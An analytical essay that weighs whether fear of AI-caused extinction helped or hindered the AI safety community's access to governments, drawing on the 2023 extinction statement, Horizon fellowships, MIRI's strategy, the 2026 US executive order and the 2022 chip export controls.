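# Did Concern About Existential Risk Help or Hinder the AI Safety Community's Access to Regulators and the Public?

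## Existential risk, the AI safety community and what counts as access

Since 2023 governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. They have also held international summits on AI safety and passed laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. People who fear that AI could wipe out humanity contributed to much of this work, but observers disagree about whether that fear helped them. Some think it gained them a hearing they would not otherwise have had. Others attribute their successes to policy fit, meaning that they proposed things officials already wanted and knew how to carry out. Still others think that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI already does (the distraction hypothesis), lost the community allies and gave its opponents something to attack.

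The answer matters to anyone who wants to influence AI policy, because it bears on what to say first. An advocate who gets twenty minutes with a legislator can talk about extinction or about fraud and child safety, but probably not both. Funders face the same choice when they decide where to put their money. If concern about extinction helped advocates gain access, those who hide it are giving up an advantage. If it hindered them, those who speak openly about it should know roughly how much access they lose.

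Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. With AI, the usual worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Legislators more often write about catastrophic risk, meaning a severe but bounded disaster, which they tend to define by the number of deaths or the amount of financial damage. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy or harm to children. Many people worry about all of these.

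The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and staff who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as a person at all cognitive tasks) as an existential risk. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recast this concern as five technical problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, including "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. Much of the field's money and many of its staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort.

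Ahmed and colleagues conducted an ethnographic study of the community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They call it an epistemic community, and *Whose Safety?* (2026), a hostile account of the field, adopts their description of researchers bound by a commitment to addressing long-term and catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping funding. Citing the same ethnography, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy for such a small group. The community was very small until recently. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called it a nascent research community, with workshops at the large AI conferences but no independent conference.

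People disagree about who belongs to the AI safety community. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, argues that engineers had worked for decades on making systems robust and reliable, and that existential risk is too narrow a lens for the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites critics who say that close ties to effective altruism and neighbouring movements made the field ideologically uniform and kept outsiders out. The field has since widened to include governance and system safety. The definition matters when judging access to regulators, because under the broad one many people in AI safety have no view about extinction, and a government that funds "AI safety" may not have listened to anyone who does.

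### Culture, motive and message

People who argue about existential-risk concern often mean different things by it. It can be a cultural background of films, novels and what people already half believe about machines that turn on their makers. It can be a person's motive for taking a job in AI policy or giving money to a research institute. It can also be a message that advocates put to officials and voters.

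People motivated by existential risk can easily send officials a message that is mostly about research funding, as Bostrom did in 2016. The White House had asked the public for comments on AI, and he replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reproduces part of the reply. Bostrom, by then the best-known writer on the danger of superintelligent machines, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to supervise a learning system when feedback is sparse and how to remove a system's incentive to resist interruption. An official could fund all four without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

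In May 2023, by contrast, the message and the motive were the same. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

This distinction determines which evidence is relevant to each claim. A poll on whether people fear extinction measures their response to a message and the culture behind it, but it cannot show whether the civil servant who designed a testing programme took the job after reading Bostrom. A law that never mentions extinction may still exist because of people whose main concern is extinction, in which case the motive helped even though the message was not used.

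### Four stages of access

"Access" is just as ambiguous. It can mean being noticed, being heard by decision-makers, having a proposal adopted, or keeping it in force. A group can do well at one stage and badly at the next, so a claim that concern about existential risk "worked" means little unless the speaker says which stage they mean.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots shows that a group can gain access to regulators without getting the policy it wants. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, traces the campaign from its launch in early 2013, when it began seeking an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. Within the year, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that had earlier negotiated over landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to take up the subject. Campaigners talked to the diplomats in person, and some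 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter. Few groups gain attention and access that quickly, yet by early 2020 there was no ban, and military research continued. Belfield suggests that one reason, which also applies to existential risk, is that nobody had deployed the weapons, so the campaigners had no figures on people harmed by them.

Belfield also borrows from the political scientist Cross a list of conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments. The issue should be uncertain and salient (salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, campaign or legislate). The experts need access to decision-makers, should get involved at an early or technocratic phase, and should be credible and more united than their rivals. The remaining condition, "policy field coherence", includes whether the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of the institutions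 they address, which is almost the same as policy fit. If Cross is right, the rival explanations of what happened after 2023 are at least partly compatible. Worry about extinction might raise salience, while policy fit helps get a proposal adopted.

In 2020 Belfield judged that most of the conditions favoured AI experts, though he expected the issue to become less novel and more politicised. His judgement deserves somewhat less weight because he works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and because his "AI community" is much wider than AI safety. The new organisations he credits to it include OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but also the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which concentrate on present harms. His listing them together is a sign that these groups were less divided before 2023.

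### The idea before 2023

The Oxford institute dates from 2005 and the Cambridge centre from 2012, so academics were working on existential risk well before the public heard much about it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that they might be unable to stop it. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave public warnings the same year. In January 2015 researchers met in Puerto Rico and produced an open letter that, by Belfield's count, over 8,000 people signed. Because the letter called for AI to be safe and beneficial, people with no opinion on extinction could comfortably sign it, and very likely many did.

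The warnings had reached President Obama by 2016. In a *Wired* interview that year, quoted by MIRI, he said that "all of us" had spoken to people like Musk who were concerned about superintelligent machines. He thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence coming, but he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats.

His officials took the same position in more detail. The White House held a workshop on safety and control in June 2016 and received 161 responses to its request for comments. In October, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council's Committee on Technology gave a reasonably fair description of the scenario, in which machines improve themselves until they escape human understanding and control, with extinction as the worst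 outcome. But it judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee gave two grounds for this. First, it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. This ground was weaker than it looked. MIRI quotes a passage in which the committee itself cited a survey of AI researchers, half of whom thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, while the covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. Second, the committee held that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already in view, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. This allowed officials to accept that the argument was not absurd without changing any policy because of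 it.

MIRI, an institute devoted to the risk that the committee had just set aside, nevertheless called the result "very promising", which shows how modest expectations were in 2016. The White House had acknowledged the problem in an official document and recommended some research. On the four-stage scale, the community had been noticed and heard, and it could claim a small part of the third stage if one disregarded the purpose of the research.

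The responses that MIRI collected show the opposition it faced. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of what AI is. Ryan Hagemann, writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, gave a more mixed reply. Stephen Smith, writing for the society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and he warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But he also called research on making AI safer urgent and asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. So in 2016 a mainstream scientific body backed much of the AI safety community's programme while rejecting the reason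 many in the community had for pursuing it.

Five years later the British government went somewhat further. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) is mostly a plan for growth, and in the foreword two ministers promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". The government focused first on existing systems, but it also wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system whose aims do not match those of people. It added that this concern was by no means confined to the fringes of the field. Under the strategy, the Office for AI was to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risks across government, and officials were to work with national security bodies and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

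That is more than a passing mention, and more than the White House had offered. But the strategy only asked civil servants to assess, monitor and consult, and it put no duty on companies building AI. It shows that the idea was in British government policy two years before Britain acted on it, so the events of 2023 should not be credited with introducing ministers to the subject.

The evidence is harder to interpret outside these two governments. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) sorted 200 guidelines and policy documents on AI from 37 countries by the kind of impact that motivated them. Short-term problems alone, such as discrimination and privacy, motivated 47 percent of the documents, and a mixture of short-term and longer-term problems motivated 52 percent. Only 1.5 percent (three documents) dealt purely with long-term problems such as misaligned or superintelligent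 AI, and according to the reviewers' breakdown these came from academic and non-profit bodies.

The figures indicate that hardly anybody wrote a guideline mainly because of long-term risk, a neglect that Corrêa and colleagues found alarming. But the 1.5 percent is not the share of guidelines that took existential risk into account, because the reviewers put existential risk in the large mixed class, alongside autonomous weapons, lost jobs and interference in elections. A document could land in that class whether it had a whole chapter on extinction or never mentioned it. 78 percent of the documents endorsed some principle of reliability, safety, security or trustworthiness, but most of their writers seem to have meant that a product should work as promised. Nearly two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, so the count describes the period before ChatGPT and doesn't show what came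 after.

Science fiction comes up in nearly all of this material. The White House committee noted that the loss-of-control scenario had long been a subject of science fiction, and the British government conceded that general AI might seem like a science-fiction concept. *White House* (Mlot, 2016), a PCMag news story on the release of the American report, opened with what the movies have taught us about government AI and told readers in its headline not to worry about killer robots. Long before Bostrom wrote his book, the *Terminator* films had given people a picture of the danger and also a reason not to take it seriously.

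Many researchers disliked these stories. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences and the humanities in the summer of 2020. The scholars described public talk about AI as split between miracle cures and menace, with tales of machines that surpass and overthrow people as the most extreme form of menace. All of them thought the split unhelpful. They blamed the media, science-fiction writers and large technology companies, and said such stories distract people from what AI can do at present. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they asked specialists what the public believes and did not ask the public. The interviews cannot show whether decades of killer-robot films made people readier to take a warning seriously or readier to laugh it off.

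A few people in the AI safety community were already considering a worse outcome than ridicule. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed among the dangers the possibility that society would fail to discuss existential safety properly. Their first example was politicisation, in which arguments about the risk might someday become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change had become tied to political party.

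## The case that existential-risk concern won attention

On this view, the AI safety community won attention because it warned of extinction. The possibility of extinction attracts news coverage, and people already knew the idea of a runaway machine from films. Some of the most respected scientists in the field signed the warnings of 2023, which made those warnings hard to dismiss. People who feared extinction had also spent years founding institutes and paying salaries, so they had staff ready when officials began looking for help. Some who hold this view also argue that advocates should tell officials plainly that they fear extinction, because softer arguments lead to weaker laws.

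### A story the public already knew

The press took an interest in existential risk from AI long before 2023, sometimes prompted by films. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005 and about 200 in British papers, and the numbers rose markedly from around 2017. When the Cambridge centre opened in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Two years later, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn readers of *The Independent* not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The films gave editors a reason to run the story, and readers needed little explanation.

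The warnings of 2023 came within about ten weeks of each other. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. At the start of April the *Financial Times* reported that more than a thousand eminent people had signed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the eventual total above 30,000, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed, the institute wanted to affect only the few companies building the largest generative models, not to halt AI progress.

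Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. In an article for *Time*, also in March, he demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by international agreement. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI (2024), his own institute. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began warning of existential risk.

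The Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. Zahn (2023) counted 350 signatories that day in the ABC News article *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The newsletter item *Extinction risk* (2023) noted that those three executives had not signed the March letter.

They could sign this time partly because the statement was only 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The *Columbia Journalism Review*, in *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), explained that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The statement's aim, according to a preamble that the German broadcaster DW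 quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. It did very well by that standard, but it gave officials who agreed with it no policy to enact.

The coverage was heavy. Within two weeks, Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) discussed how many prominent people had made such warnings. The *Columbia Journalism Review* suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, since experts were now debating it as one. Critics of the warnings do not dispute that the subject sells, and *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which collects their objections, lists media companies among those who profit from talk of extinction.

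In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it. They used software to label the type of situation described in each sentence about AI, and found that the share of warnings tripled. Two people then independently read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent.

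These figures support the case less than they seem to. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to fears about particular uses of AI, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats, the category most likely to include talk of extinction, roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. But that category also includes any loose mention of "AI risks". The articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the rise. The data also end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement.

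The Swedish press followed a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of articles about short-term risks rose most, while the number about long-term risks, including existential risk, rose more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

Some evidence suggests that the coverage affected people who saw it. For *AI X-risk in the news*, researchers showed Americans articles and videos from the spring of 2023 and asked them before and after how concerned they were on a scale from 0 to 10. Each group had about 50 people. Two pieces from *Time* and one from CNBC raised the average by 1.3 points, and two from Fox News raised it by 0.9 and 0.7. Those are noticeable shifts for a single news item. But the groups were small, and people who are asked the same question again right after a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher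 hopes for.

### Eminent signatories

Hinton can tell a senator that AI may kill everyone without first showing that he is not a crank, which a think-tank researcher would have to do. The Center for AI Safety plainly understood this. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with "Top AI Scientists Warn" and described a "historic coalition" of AI experts, along with philosophers, lawyers, physicists and pandemic scientists. MIRI had been making the same argument since about 2003 with much less success, and it acknowledged that public statements by Hinton and Bengio were "pivotal" in getting others to take extinction seriously.

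Officials paid attention to concerns about existential risk. Asked by reporters about the statement, the White House press secretary said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. *Extinction risk* told its readers to compare her reactions in March and in May to see how seriously governments had begun to take AI safety. Later in 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with experts, by asking those present for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended and wrote that at the start of that year MIRI would not have predicted such interest.

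The executives' signatures had more mixed effects. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records the complaint that some of the leading signatories ran the companies and could have paused, and quotes the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who called the statement "openly regulatory interference". Other critics in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* say that talk of existential risk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. These critics think the influence was undeserved, but they agree that the signatories had it, so their criticism supports the case that the warning won attention.

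### Organisations built before there was demand

An open letter needs people to draft it, collect signatures and answer journalists' questions. The Future of Life Institute had been doing this sort of work since 2014. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), which gives a chronology of the early field, records that soon after the institute began, Musk gave it $10 million for a research programme. The Center for AI Safety was much newer but also had funding, including a $5.2 million grant in late 2022, a few months before the statement.

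That grant came from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of its money, and it has close ties to effective altruism. It was funding work in Washington well before ChatGPT. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), it gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million ahead of the centre's launch in 2019, and $42 million more in 2021. In the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, another think tank the government relies on, $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. By the time Congress wanted experts on AI, Open Philanthropy had already funded programmes at several of the institutions that Congress would normally ask.

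Politico's report was mostly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon finds people with technical knowledge, trains them, and places them in government offices and think tanks. It pays their salaries, so congressional offices get an expert for free. A 1970 law allows non-profits to do this. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first cohort, and Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows with such funding.

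The three senators who led AI legislation under Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI companies; his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET. Photographs from inside the September forum, which was closed to the press, showed at least two fellows attending.

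Horizon and its funder disputed what this meant. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

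Several offices also played down what the fellows did. Senator Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research funding. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff. Politico established where the fellows worked and who funded them, but it did not identify a bill clause that a fellow had written or a decision that would have gone differently without them.

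Both sides agreed that offices accepted the help because they had hardly any technical staff of their own. Founders Pledge's donor recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, notes that fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs go into government, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge later counted more than 50 fellows and reported that all who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was trying to raise money for Horizon, so its praise needs some discounting, but the counts are fairly easy to check.

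Concern about extinction was mainly a motive here, since a fellow could spend a year in the Senate without mentioning it. Sometimes, though, people raised it with policymakers directly. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist with ties to effective altruism, sent out a plan for licensing advanced AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND later said, it was not final. In September he testified about existential risks to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

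### The argument for saying it plainly

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023), an essay on a forum where much of the community debates strategy, argues that donors and researchers who fear extinction should tell officials so. If advocates hide that fear, they might instead persuade lawmakers to act against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or against models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies could then spend heavily to solve those problems, comply with the law and go on building more capable systems. The rules would not have addressed the risk of extinction that led the advocates to seek them.

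Going back for a second law is harder than getting the right one first. Advocates have to get another hearing, convince lawmakers that there is a much graver danger, and explain why they never mentioned it. Meanwhile, officials have got used to the existing rules and the reasons given for them, and those who accepted a short delay to AI's economic benefits now learn that they must wait longer for quite different reasons. The essay also imagines a newspaper story about Luddites who infiltrate political elites because they fear the Terminator, and argues that any plan that collapses when officials read such a story is a bad plan. Politico's report was fairly similar to that story. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask the fellows' ties, and that there should be "full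 disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Hostile politicians have since put much more emphasis on the funding.

The essay also warns plain speakers that governments may want a technology once they hear it is dangerous, and that intelligence agencies will listen far more closely to what a system can do than to what might go wrong. Advocates can also embarrass themselves by borrowing other people's worries. One group claimed on its web page that AI would more likely than not let criminals hack everything and shut down the internet, a story that a security expert would have picked apart.

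Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One thought the loss of trust was exaggerated, since officials are used to people who press for a measure without giving every reason. This reader also believed that contacts made over modest policies would help with ambitious ones later. Another compared two strategies, assuming an 80 percent chance that AI passes human ability slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes, and a 20 percent chance that it does so very fast. A strategy that works half the time in the slow case and never in the fast one would succeed 40 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5), while one that works 5 percent of the time in either case would succeed 5 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. People will accept a good deal of compromise to get imperfect regulation if they think it can provide useful time, but not if they think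 it only postpones the disaster.

Neither side offered much evidence. The essay's main example of a politician's reaction to plain speech concerns Michael Cohen, a researcher who told the House of Commons in January 2023 that AI might kill everyone. The essay names no law that failed in the way it predicts. Its author later added a note saying it no longer fully represented his views.

MIRI went further than anyone else in acting on the argument. For most of its history it had done technical research and addressed technical people. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably come first, because research was going too slowly and the public and officials had been more receptive than it expected. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* states that the aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI argued that because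 legislators compromise, a law strong enough to prevent extinction will survive the process only if they understand that the alternative is the death of everyone, including their own children. It added that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but said something weaker in public. It accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, was not convinced. In a note to the January announcement, she wrote that stronger technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She did not expect substantial regulatory success within one to three years.

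The strategy document promised a short book for general readers. It came out in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent system with present methods, it will kill us all. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Reviewers disagreed sharply, with some finding the argument clear and alarming and others finding it overconfident. Complete candour therefore won attention, even for authors whom many in politics would have thought too extreme to give a platform. But MIRI judges success by whether it achieves an international halt, and no government has agreed to one.

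### ChatGPT, and the limits of attention

ChatGPT complicates this case because it appeared four months before the pause letter. Tens of millions of people tried it, and they might have started worrying about AI even if nobody had written a letter. At most of the news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, at least half of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT by name. The researchers made no claim about what caused the change. MIRI itself credits the release of ChatGPT with widening the range of opinions about AI that people treat as respectable.

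By 2016 the AI safety community already had a well-known book, famous supporters and a widely signed open letter, yet the White House left its policy unchanged. Frightening stakes, a familiar story and famous names were therefore not enough without a product that people could try. We cannot compare 2023 with a version of it that had ChatGPT but no AI safety community. ChatGPT explains why there was so much more coverage, but the community's earlier work better explains why hundreds of scientists and executives compared AI with nuclear war, and why the Senate majority leader used the community's slang.

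Attention was also easier to win than policy. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey of 2,407 Americans in which 59 percent supported the pause, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a poll from that July in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with the extinction statement. But no government imposed a pause, and the licensing plans that circulated in Congress in 2023 have not become law, although their supporters had sympathetic senators and well-placed staff.

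*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a more hopeful account. It describes a progression from expert alarm in 2023 to new government institutions by 2025, and concludes that a fringe concern has become a mainstream political priority. Britain did found its AI Safety Institute within six months of the extinction statement. But the timing doesn't show how much of this was due to the warnings rather than to ChatGPT or ministers' other aims for AI. The paper also acknowledges that greater concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

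## The case that success came from fitting policymakers' priorities

People who hold this view think the AI safety community succeeded when it offered officials something they could use. A frightening warning may get an advocate a meeting with a minister, but the minister still has to work within a budget, a set of legal powers and commitments the government has already made. Officials can fairly easily adopt a proposal that fits these constraints, but they tend to praise other proposals without acting on them.

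Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) make this case most clearly in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, a paper on how governments should study and regulate AI systems with which people form long relationships, such as companion chatbots. As evidence of the AI safety community's success, they cite the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the regular summits. They grant that a "cultural sensation around existential risks" might have helped attract attention, but they attribute the community's "true success" to its fit with what policymakers already preferred: numerical evidence, concrete measures, and additions to existing rules.

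### Numbers, measures and additions

Officials like numbers because they look rigorous and clear, and the AI safety community could supply them through model evaluations. Testers give a model a fixed set of tasks, such as finding security flaws in software, count how many it completes, and compare the result with earlier models or a limit chosen in advance. A civil servant who feels unable to judge an argument about the goals of future machines can still put a score in a briefing and check a year later whether it has risen.

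Benchmark scores can mislead. Pi and colleagues mention the criticism that benchmarks miss the credible risks and that people pass off better results as progress in safety. One participant in their discussions found that anecdotes often made evidence more compelling. But many regulators employ few social scientists apart from economists, which makes it harder to get other kinds of evidence into policy.

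The paper's examples of concrete measures are red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and robustness tests, which check whether it still works on unusual or hostile inputs. A regulator can require either one in a contract or code of practice, specify who must do it and by when, and check afterwards that they did.

Adding to existing rules is easier than adopting sweeping new ones. A new law needs time in the legislature, a majority and perhaps a new agency, and opponents can try to stop it at each step. Adding a test to a standard that engineers already follow may need only a decision by the body that maintains the standard. On this view, it is unsurprising that the plans for licensing AI companies that circulated in Congress in 2023 failed, since they would have created a new system of permission.

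### One workshop in Britain

The evidence for this is thin. Pi and colleagues held a workshop in Britain with 13 people: five university researchers, four practitioners from regulatory bodies, and four people from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. The remarks about the AI safety community opened a discussion of how to get behavioural research into policy, and the workshop was not designed to test why governments founded safety institutes. One researcher sorted the notes into themes, two others reviewed them, and the participants could comment on the draft. Pi and colleagues call the result a "synthesized account", not a record of what the group agreed.

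They also note that most participants worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI. Some may therefore have been explaining their own field's success, and may well have preferred to credit good strategy over a well-timed scare.

The paper's example of good numerical evidence is the British AI Safety Institute's evaluation work, but the creation of such institutes is among the successes to be explained. Britain got the evaluations only after it founded the institute, so they might explain why ministers kept it or why other countries copied it, but not why it exists. The discussion also covered only successes. A proper test would also look for proposals that fitted policymakers' priorities well and failed. Bostrom's "shovel ready" research topics of 2016 are one candidate, since they required little and the White House still did not change its policy.

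Cross supports the general idea better than this workshop does, listing something close to policy fit among the conditions under which experts persuade governments. But Cross lists several conditions, while Pi and colleagues attribute success almost entirely to this one.

### Threats that officials already handle

A more specific version of the view concerns security, where governments have agencies, budgets and trained staff for dealing with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and rival powers. An advocate who warns that a model could help someone break into a hospital's network is talking to people whose job is to prevent that, but usually no one in government is responsible for preventing a loss of control over AI.

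American policy in 2026 supports this version fairly well. President Trump had tried to minimise AI regulation, including state regulation. In April Anthropic said it would limit the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's justification, which mentions "new national security considerations" and deploying the best technology quickly against any threat.

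The order has all three elements of policy fit. The National Security Agency will set a threshold on a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The measure is concrete, with a time limit and named agencies. It also builds on existing practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

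Even so, the order nearly failed. The White House called off a signing in May because Trump worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made the scheme mandatory, but the final text ruled out any compulsory licence and cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Rivalry with China can help a proposal that promises to keep America ahead, but here it gave officials a reason to weaken the order.

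*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, describes a similar pattern outside America. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that tries to interest officials in catastrophic risk. According to the essay, the latest G7 ministerial declaration covered cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats but left out loss of control. CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

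These counts need some care because they relied on exact words. A reader's check found that about 7 percent of the submissions raised something like loss of control. The counts also reflect what organisations chose to write, which may differ from what officials wanted to hear. Only 32 submissions mentioned biological risk, so even a clear national security threat can get little attention.

### The chip controls of October 2022

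The most consequential example came before ChatGPT, on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of high-performance chips, especially those meant for AI, and of the equipment for making them. Companies could apply for a licence, but officials would refuse by default.

Some critics think the AI safety community was behind this. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) said public documents showed that longtermists were "key players" in the decision. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future and overlap heavily with effective altruism. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said the controls showed every sign of having been directed by CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded.

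The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for which reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, documents much of the story behind these claims. While Jason Matheny led CSET, its scholars Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging America and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, where CSET alumni worked in the National Security Council and the White House science office. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats a description of Matheny as one of the movement's luminaries.

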